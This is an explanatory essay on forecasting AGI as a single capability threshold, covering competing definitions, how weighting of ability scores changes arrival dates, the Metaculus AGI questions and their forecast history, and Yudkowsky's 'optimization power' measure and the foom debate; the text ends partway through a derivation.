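# AGI as a Single Forecasting Threshold, and Whether AI Capability Can Be Reduced to One Number

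## What a single-threshold forecast is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive work. Several leading AI companies say it is their goal, and researchers regularly publish predictions of when it will arrive, although there is no agreed test for it. A single-threshold forecast treats AGI as one event that happens when AI reaches some level of capability, and the forecaster gives probabilities for when that will be.

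The lack of a test began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with that phrase. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Two weeks later Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that machines had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, and by others still lacked essential faculties. A forecast of AGI in 2026 could therefore be too late, correct or too early, depending on a definition the forecast may never have stated.

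### The term and its neighbours

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about nanotechnology and the risk of war. Gubrud used it to mean "systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which could reason with general knowledge and be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase spread independently of that paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel (2011) recounts this in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

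In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the name "AGI" suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The name described a research programme, which can proceed without defining exactly when AGI has been achieved, but a company that promises to build AGI needs that definition, and so does a forecaster who predicts when it will arrive.

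The most quoted definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying it has to decide how to count work (by hours, wages or number of occupations) and how large a share "most" is. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A brilliant system that could not work unsupervised might meet this definition but not the Charter's. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets a higher bar than either. It requires automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

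Four related targets turn up in the same discussions, and forecasters sometimes swap one for another without notice.

- Human-level AI is AI that can do the jobs people ordinarily do. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, as *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay on the history of these terms, recounts.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
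- Transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, the definition that Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, gave in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.
- Superintelligence is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", according to Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

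The same label can refer to different thresholds. Bostrom also uses the term HLMI, but defines it as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. That is far easier to achieve than AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

### Three steps inside one question

"When will AGI arrive?" looks like one question, and answering it takes three steps. Someone combines many abilities into one quantity, someone chooses the value of that quantity that counts as AGI, and a forecaster spreads probability over the dates on which AI might reach that value. In the simplest version, a system has scores x₁, x₂, … xₙ on n abilities. Each ability gets a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and the combined score is

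S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The arrival date D is the first time any system's S reaches the threshold L. The forecast is a curve that gives, for each date t, the probability that D falls on or before t.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few discussions of AGI that specify both the weights and the threshold. It uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI Score", and the threshold for AGI is 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new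 information.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues sets a threshold but no date. The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how a date can be added. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues, and 1,714 of them answered on HLMI. Half the participants were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a year for each; the other half were given three time horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied a probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

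Estimating when a threshold will be reached introduces its own errors, even when the definition stays the same. Among people who had read the same definition, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

### Taking the steps apart

A person can accept one of these steps without accepting the others. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then tried to turn that into a formal measure, in work that *agi (disambiguation)* dates to 2008. A system can score higher or lower on their measure, but no score marks the start of AGI. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to popularise the term, told Musser that "the human level is an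 arbitrary point". Scientific American quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. A person can hold either opinion and still believe that capability is a single rising number.

A forecast can also set several thresholds on one scale. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, using the share of paid human tasks that AI could feasibly automate as the scale. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and a 50% chance of reaching 99% within 50 years. Two forecasters who agreed on these estimates would therefore give dates for AGI 25 years apart if one defined it as 90% of tasks and the other as 99%.

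Transformative AI, by contrast, is a threshold with no underlying scale of ability. Karnofsky defined it by its effect on the world, and deliberately allowed for systems that lack many human abilities. One can forecast such an event without ever scoring a model, just as one can forecast a recession without a theory of what an economy is. But the definition leaves it somewhat vague what the event would look like. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. A profit threshold is more precise. According to press reports relayed in *agi (disambiguation)*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits. However, profit measures business success, and a company could reach that figure with a narrow product that sold very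 well.

A forecaster can try to avoid the vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether and when the predicted event has happened, as the forecasting site Metaculus does for its AGI questions. These criteria make the answer checkable by fixing in advance how capabilities are combined and where the threshold lies, so the argument shifts to whether the writer chose them well.

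### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose two AI systems are each scored out of 100 on mathematics, writing and learning from experience. One evaluator cares most about mathematics and weights the three scores 50%, 30% and 20%. Another cares most about learning and weights them 20%, 30% and 50%.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Learning | Mathematics-heavy score | Learning-heavy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
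| System A | 70 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both evaluators set the AGI threshold at 65, and every ability of both systems improves by 5 points a year. On the mathematics-heavy score, System A crosses the threshold after one year and System B after three. On the learning-heavy score, System B still takes three years, but System A takes four. The evaluators agree on every test result, the threshold and the rate of progress, but they disagree about which system reaches AGI first, and one announces AGI two years before the other.

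System B's date stays the same because a perfectly even system gets the same score under any weights. Weights matter only to the extent that abilities are uneven, and those of current AI are very uneven, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. But if System A had beaten System B on all three abilities, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead.

The same thing happens with real scores. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that the equal weights used by Hendrycks and colleagues amount to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. Reynolds argues that a system that cannot retain anything lacks something more basic than one that is merely slow. He offers illustrative weights based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score on its published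 results from 57% to about 64%. But they fit poorly with his own complaint, because they give long-term memory storage only 7%, so the zero that worried him lowers GPT-5's score less than it did under equal weights.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the weights equal and changes the averaging. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

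Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more, until in the limit only the weakest ability counts. GPT-5 gets 58% at p = 1 (Fourati's figure is a point above the original), 16% at p = 0, which is the geometric mean, and 0% at p = −1. Fourati's preferred summary averages over that whole range and comes to 24%. The 16% is somewhat suspect because it depends on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement a million times smaller would turn 16% into about 4%.

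Better psychology alone would not settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, distinguishes the list of ten abilities, which predates the dispute over AI, from the weighting, which was chosen later, specifically for machines.

How much the method of combining ability scores matters depends on where the threshold is set. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100%, which a system reaches only with full marks on all ten abilities, whichever positive weights or whichever of Fourati's averages is used. The method therefore changes how close current AI appears to AGI (57%, 64% or 24% of the way), and any forecast that extrapolates the score, but not the threshold itself. HLMI is similar because it requires every task. The method matters more for the Charter's "most economically valuable work", because a system can qualify with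 gaps, and the weights determine which gaps are allowed.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some forecasters defend treating AGI as a single event because a date for crossing one threshold, though rough, gives people something to plan around and can be proven wrong. A second view, developed on the online forum LessWrong, is that capability is one quantity, called optimization power, which measures how improbable a system's results would have been without that system. Critics of both views reply that any single number hides the structure of capability. Others would stop forecasting AGI altogether, with or without narrower milestones in its place.

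The argument between them turns on four points:

- whether anyone can define a single number for capability in principle, without slipping in a choice of weights;
- whether the results of many benchmarks fall along one dimension in practice;
- whether a forecaster can extend the trend in such a number to a threshold and trust the date that comes out;
- how much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from people dating different events.

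## The case for forecasting one threshold event

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* every autumn. In each edition he scores the previous edition's predictions and ends with new ones for the next twelve months. In October 2026 he judged that two of the previous year's ten predictions had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed. The last of the nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that it is the only one of the nine without a definition, whereas some expert panels write down a definition before they ask for a date.

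Defenders of single-event forecasting can accept that complaint in full, because they are defending forecasts of a threshold that someone has defined in writing. A date for such a threshold is useful in ways that a general impression of fast progress is not.

### What a dated event is good for

A dated forecast can turn out wrong. A curve over dates contains a yes-or-no forecast for every date on it. In February 2025 the forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 10 October 2026. No developer has reported a system that met the criteria by then. The usual penalty for a probability forecast, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. On that date the crowd scores 0.25²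 = 0.0625, and someone who had said 60% scores 0.36.

One such result reveals little about who forecasts well. If someone says 70% for events that happen 60% of the time, it would take roughly 170 resolved questions to detect the error with ordinary statistical confidence. AGI will arrive at most once, so the crowd's forecasting skill has to be judged on other questions. On 64 questions about AI, the Metaculus community averaged a Brier score of 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company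 leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd could make this comparison only because people had made forecasts specific enough to check.

Written criteria also let strangers answer the same question. About 1,900 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast by July 2026, and their median is meaningful only if they were all estimating the date of the same event. Other sites can also reuse the question, as Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, did in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Traders there put the expected date in 2036. That date is an average, which tends to be later than a median because a small chance of a very late date pulls it up, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

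The whole curve is useful for planning. Suppose an institute is considering a six-year research programme that would be worthless once AGI exists. The July 2026 curve on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. Linear interpolation between those points gives about a 57% chance that AGI arrives before July 2032, so a programme starting in July 2026 would have about a 43% chance of finishing before AGI. A two-year programme would have about a 72% chance.

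Forecasters can also date other forecasts from the event. Metaculus asks what the world will be like "five years after AGI", and the median answers include a US employment-to-population ratio of 39.7%, world economic growth of 7.41% a year and a 1% chance of human extinction. Far fewer people have answered these questions (35 for the one on growth), but nobody could have asked them without an event to count from.

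All of this would hold for any well-defined event. Some defenders go further and argue that certain thresholds matter in themselves, and the usual candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work, measured by the hours it used to take, and does it so fast that its part takes no time. People do the rest at their old speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of

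1 / (1 − f).

At f = 90% the factor is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The human limit disappears only at 100%, and even then the computing power needed for experiments sets another limit. By this reasoning, the last one percent changes more than the first ninety, yet it would barely change an average score across many abilities. The Automated Coder milestone, described in gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, is a threshold based on similar reasoning.

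### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether an event is defined well enough to forecast. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but exercises no judgement, could answer it without asking what any of its words mean. "Will AI be as intelligent as people by 2030?" fails because she would know everything that every AI did in 2030 and still have to ask what "as intelligent" means. "AGI 2027" also fails, as do the declarations that Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or test. "Will one AI system score at least 90% on this set of questions by 2030?" would pass if the writer also specified who may run the test and under what conditions.

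A question writer can close the remaining gaps by naming a judge. The Metaculus question above accepts a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, only if the site's administrators consider it well designed. Whether a test is good enough then becomes a fact about what the administrators decide. The clairvoyant can look that up, but the forecaster has to predict the administrators as well as the AI. Naming a judge can also put forecasters off. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among industry experts, and one commenter who wanted to bet declined, saying industry experts are biased.

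Making a forecasting question more precise usually makes it less relevant. Most people want to know roughly whether machines can take over human intellectual work, and no existing test measures that. To pass the clairvoyance test, a question writer substitutes tests that do exist, but a system can pass those without having the general ability, or have the ability and fail them. For example, someone could fine-tune an existing language model on the few listed tasks and settle the question without making the model any more general.

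Defining the threshold by a consequence of AI, rather than by a test, helps make the forecast relevant. A contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of one forecasting group's estimates, favours asking when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. The clairvoyant could answer that from statistics, and the measure would work even if AI had overpowered humanity and GDP had collapsed. But energy use would rise only after the decisive systems existed, perhaps years after, so the date would be a poor guide for anyone hoping to prepare.

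### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has run two questions about general AI since 2020. The earlier and easier one is by Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation;
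- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns (if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, what is too big?);
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
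- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of specialised programs.

The stricter question dates from August 2020. Its tasks need only be possible for some humans. The system must again be unified, and it must:

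- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and other researchers;
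- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt.

For the Turing test and the model car, a single demonstration is enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

Current AI can do most of what is on these lists. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four weak criteria as met. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, leaving only the Atari game. The count is a little generous because it combines three models and the question requires one, though a later model could presumably do all three. It is also unlikely that a model trained on much of the internet saw fewer than ten SAT exams, as the question requires, and outsiders cannot check. These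 doubts concern the question's formal conditions rather than AI's ability to do the tasks. The Atari game is the only task on the list that no general model has publicly completed on the stated terms.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because the player must make many correct moves before scoring any points. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 had met the weak question in spirit by 2020, and that the question stayed open because it required one unified system that could learn this game in under 100 hours. When whybyfire tested OpenAI's computer-using agent, Operator, on games, Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive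 environments without written instructions, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The main obstacle now may be that no company gains much from teaching its model a game from 1984, in which case the resolution date will partly reflect how interested companies are in doing so.

OpenAI's models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024, and interview-style coding problems are well within the reach of current systems. The strict question remains open mainly because it also requires an AI to build a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition overly stringent because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote jobs without being able to build anything.

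That lag is shrinking. In August 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete any of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot by itself, and that people with AI help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that in May 2026 Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes to complete every task alone except repositioning a ball. Directing a four-legged robot is very different from fitting small parts together, but the Metaculus criterion assumes "appropriate actuators", so it tests the AI more than the robot hardware.

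A judge in the two-hour Turing test could quickly identify a commercial chatbot, however capable it was, because companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests and to say that they are machines. Before any model could pass, somebody would have to build a version designed to pose as human and then organise the test.

While 80,000 Hours finds the strict question too demanding, others find it too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only seven traders, the price implied a 76% chance that the system that settles the question will not deserve to be called AGI. Both complaints can be right, because the criteria include a manual skill that is unnecessary for office work but omit the ability to carry a project through for weeks, which office work requires.

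### How the dates have moved

The weak question's median was 2050 in early 2020. It later fell to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported at the time. By late October 2025 the median had moved later, to October 2027, and January 2026 passed with the question still open. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters had a median of 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The September 2026 date has now also passed with no reported resolution.

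In 2020, the median forecast for the strict question was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. More recent figures from Metaculus, 80,000 Hours and Longterm Wiki go up and down.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
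| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median moved three years later during 2025 and then about two and a half years earlier by July 2026. The gap between the 25% and 75% dates also narrowed, from nearly 17 years to eight and a half. FutureSearch found the same turn among well-known individual forecasters. Several moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. This kind of record is useful for tracking opinion because the event stays fixed while expectations change.

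### Whether forecasters read the fine print

The event stays fixed only if forecasters answer the question as written. Critics suspect that many see the phrase "general AI" and answer using their own definition, without reading the criteria. There is some reason to think so. Read literally, the weak question excludes chatbots that admit to being chatbots and probably most models trained on the open internet, yet in July 2026 its median forecast was little more than a year away.

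Some people do read the criteria. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 specifically because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. The two Metaculus medians are also limited evidence. They have been years apart throughout, and they would match if everyone were responding only to the term "AGI". But the questions' titles differ too, so a forecaster could produce the gap by noticing the word "weakly" and reading no further.

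Defenders can reply that forecasts are scored against the criteria, so people who forecast from their own idea of AGI will score worse. That incentive is strong in a market that closes in December but weak for a question that may stay open until 2036. A better safeguard is to compare the forecast with forecasts for the individual criteria, since the chance of meeting all four by a given date cannot exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one. If a crowd gives weak AGI a 50% chance by September 2027 but gives the Montezuma's Revenge criterion only a 30% chance by then, its forecasts are inconsistent, most likely because people skipped the criteria.

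Even if forecasters state their criteria carefully, the criteria can be lost when others report the forecast. For example, The Decoder announced "human-like AI by 2026" in a headline, but the forecast was for a system that could hold a typed conversation, resolve pronouns, do school mathematics and play one old video game.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving used a metaphor that explains why this looseness did little harm for years but now does a lot. He compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a drive, which is a good target from far away but a poor one from nearby. A driver leaving New York needs to know only that the Bay Area is in the west. Once there, the driver has to choose between San Francisco and San Jose, which are an hour apart, and "the Bay Area" is too vague to help with that choice. Toner describes the same difficulty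 in *The term AGI is almost useless*, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points that looks different from a distance and up close.

Suppose the loosest reasonable definition of AGI is met five years before the strictest. That gap is a tenth of the length of a 50-year forecast but the full length of a five-year one. The forecaster's uncertainty about progress widens this difference, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a 50-year forecast is already uncertain by 20 years, the uncertainty over definitions barely raises the total, to √(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6 years. If a five-year forecast is uncertain by three years, the total almost doubles, to √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 years. Arguing about definitions is therefore a poor use of a forecaster's time in the first case, but the most useful thing to do in the second.

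Metaculus's median forecasts provide a check on this. In 2020 the weak event was about 30 years away and the strict one about 50, so the choice of definition accounted for 20 of the 50 years, or 40%. In July 2026 the two medians were 3.2 years apart and the strict one was 4.3 years away, so the share was 74%. The gap between them shrank rather than staying at five years or any other figure, but the time left until the strict event shrank faster. Even the 40% in 2020 was not negligible, so the vague target was a rougher guide from far away than the metaphor suggests.

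Forecasting one threshold is therefore still reasonable, provided the forecaster now defines it precisely. A threshold such as the automation of AI research remains useful as the event approaches if people applying its definition would disagree about the date by months, rather than by years as they would with AGI.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a LessWrong post, argues that people disagree over whether AGI has arrived because it is so close, just as "Let's go to New York!" loses its meaning once you are in Times Square. But people can also disagree about a destination because nobody ever knew where it was. One reader objected that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, and that this doesn't show it is near.

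## The case for one quantity: optimization power

Two people who disagree about where AGI begins can still agree that one system is more capable than another. If they had a unit for capability, they could argue about the size of the difference without settling what counts as AGI. In autumn 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a unit in two blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, which dozens of later LessWrong posts cite. In his view, a capable agent brings about results that would hardly ever happen without it. The rarer a result would be without the agent, the greater the agent's optimization power.

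### Counting the better outcomes

In a toy version of the calculation, twenty switches are each as likely to be on as off, and an agent wants as many on as possible.

1. List the possible outcomes. Twenty switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings.
2. Rank them by the agent's preferences. Here more switches on is better, and settings with the same number on are tied.
3. Choose a baseline, a measure of how likely each outcome would be without the agent. Here all settings are equally likely, so counting them is enough.
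4. Find the share of outcomes, under that baseline, that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved.

Then

optimization power = log₂(1 / share).

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each additional bit means that half as large a share of the possible settings is at least as good as the agent's result. Suppose the agent turns on 18 of the 20 switches. There are 190 settings with exactly 18 on, 20 with 19 on and one with all 20 on, so 211 settings are at least as good. That is 211 of 1,048,576 possible settings, or about 1 in 4,970, which equals 12.3 bits.

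| Switches on | Settings at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits |

The last switch adds 4.4 bits, almost as many as the five switches from 10 to 15 add together. Bits measure how rare a result is, which can be quite different from how much better it is in the task's own units.

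Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the shares are usually tiny. Someone randomly shuffling a book's letters would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Likewise, almost every arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms is useless for travel, so the Corolla scores very high even though better cars are possible.

The score depends on the ranking and the baseline as well as the result. If the agent had wanted the switches off, leaving all 20 on would score 0 bits, because every setting is at least as good as the worst one. If each switch had a 90% chance of being on without the agent, 18 or more would be on about 68% of the time, and that result would score 0.6 bits instead of 12.3. Critics have since disputed whether any baseline is the right one and proposed other measures.

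Nobody can do the calculation exactly outside small, formal problems like this one, as Yudkowsky said from the start. He offered optimization power as a "gold standard" that practical measures could approximate, and compared it to perfect Bayesian reasoning, which nobody can carry out either.

### What the number was for

The share in step 4 is also the probability of doing at least that well by luck, so a high score is evidence that something was steering towards the result. But this works only if the observer has some idea of the goal. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky addresses this by taking into account the length of the goal's description. Describing a random-looking sequence as the goal takes about as long as reporting the flips, so assuming a mind explains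 nothing. Nor is a mind needed to explain a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is a complete description. Describing something as an optimizer is useful when its goal is short to state and its route to the goal is hard to predict.

An observer may not need to know the final goal. *Optimization* gives the example of alien machinery whose cables turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. A human engineer could recognise that such cables carry electricity extraordinarily well without knowing what the aliens wanted electricity for.

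One reader pointed out that a high score is not enough to infer an optimizer. If any optimizer likely to be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The observer therefore also needs some expectation of how powerful the optimizer would be.

The concept was also meant to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky considers a chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player can't reliably predict either man's next move, and would make the same guess for both. But believing that Kasparov is better still lets the weak player predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport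 can predict the arrival without predicting any of the turns. A commenter replied that this is true of any control system. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, for example, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it means that this kind of predictability is a sign of optimization but not of intelligence.

The third use matters most for AGI. Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds that have little in common with people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he imagines the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, and argues that IQ tests would be just as parochial for machines. Comparing how much utility two agents obtain does not work either, because utility has no fixed unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five leaves its preferences unchanged. The share of outcomes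 at least as good as the one achieved also stays the same, so it at least gives agents with different goals scores in the same unit.

Measuring optimization power also corrects for people's tendency to give no credit for a solution that is obvious to them, however unlikely it would be to arise by chance. Yudkowsky thought this tendency was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress.

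### Why bits are not intelligence

A metal bar that pushes all twenty switches up at once scores 20 bits, as many as any mind could. The economist Robin Hanson, who then shared a blog with Yudkowsky, pointed out in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth can also produce improbable results. Yudkowsky replied that he did not "directly equate intelligence to some number of bits" of power in an arbitrary domain.

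Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains "cross-domain" with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, is like the bee because it could only play chess. "Efficient" separates engineers from natural selection, which has produced astonishing designs in every domain of life but needed billions of years of trial and error. A reader of *Optimization* noted that without some allowance for the resources used, the best algorithm for most problems would be to try every possibility.

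Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this made little sense, and that an economist would instead describe how output on each task varies with each input. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second may be much better designed, because 80-bit solutions are much rarer. Computing operations are also easier to count than other resources, and nobody can add up the resources a writer uses when drawing on a thousand memories to produce one essay.

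Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences". In this ordering, one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, but some pairs can't be ranked. If one AI is better at chess and another at designing proteins, neither is necessarily more intelligent. Systems A and B, which had uneven scores in mathematics, writing and learning, also couldn't be ranked until an evaluator chose weights. Optimization power is a single number only for a given domain, ranking of outcomes and baseline. Anyone who wants one number for intelligence still has to decide how much each domain counts, and Yudkowsky did not offer a way to do that.

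### From a measure to a forecast

The concept entered forecasting through a long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky on their blog, mostly in late 2008. They debated whether an AI able to improve itself could go from less than human ability to overwhelming power within days or weeks, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

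Yudkowsky's argument relies on a distinction between an optimizer and its products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats did not improve natural selection. People have produced science and computers, and their inventions have accumulated faster and faster because each one makes others easier to invent, but human brains are much the same as the first farmers' were. An AI that could rewrite its own code would end the separation between optimizer and product, since its products would include better versions of itself. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to plot optimized products against the optimization power that went into them, rather than against time. He argued that if this relationship is applied to an AI that feeds its output back into its own design, progress is either flat, because the AI is too weak to improve itself much, or explosive.

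*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts this as a question about returns on investment. Yudkowsky borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. By analogy, suppose each unit of improvement in an AI enables k further units. A first unit then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

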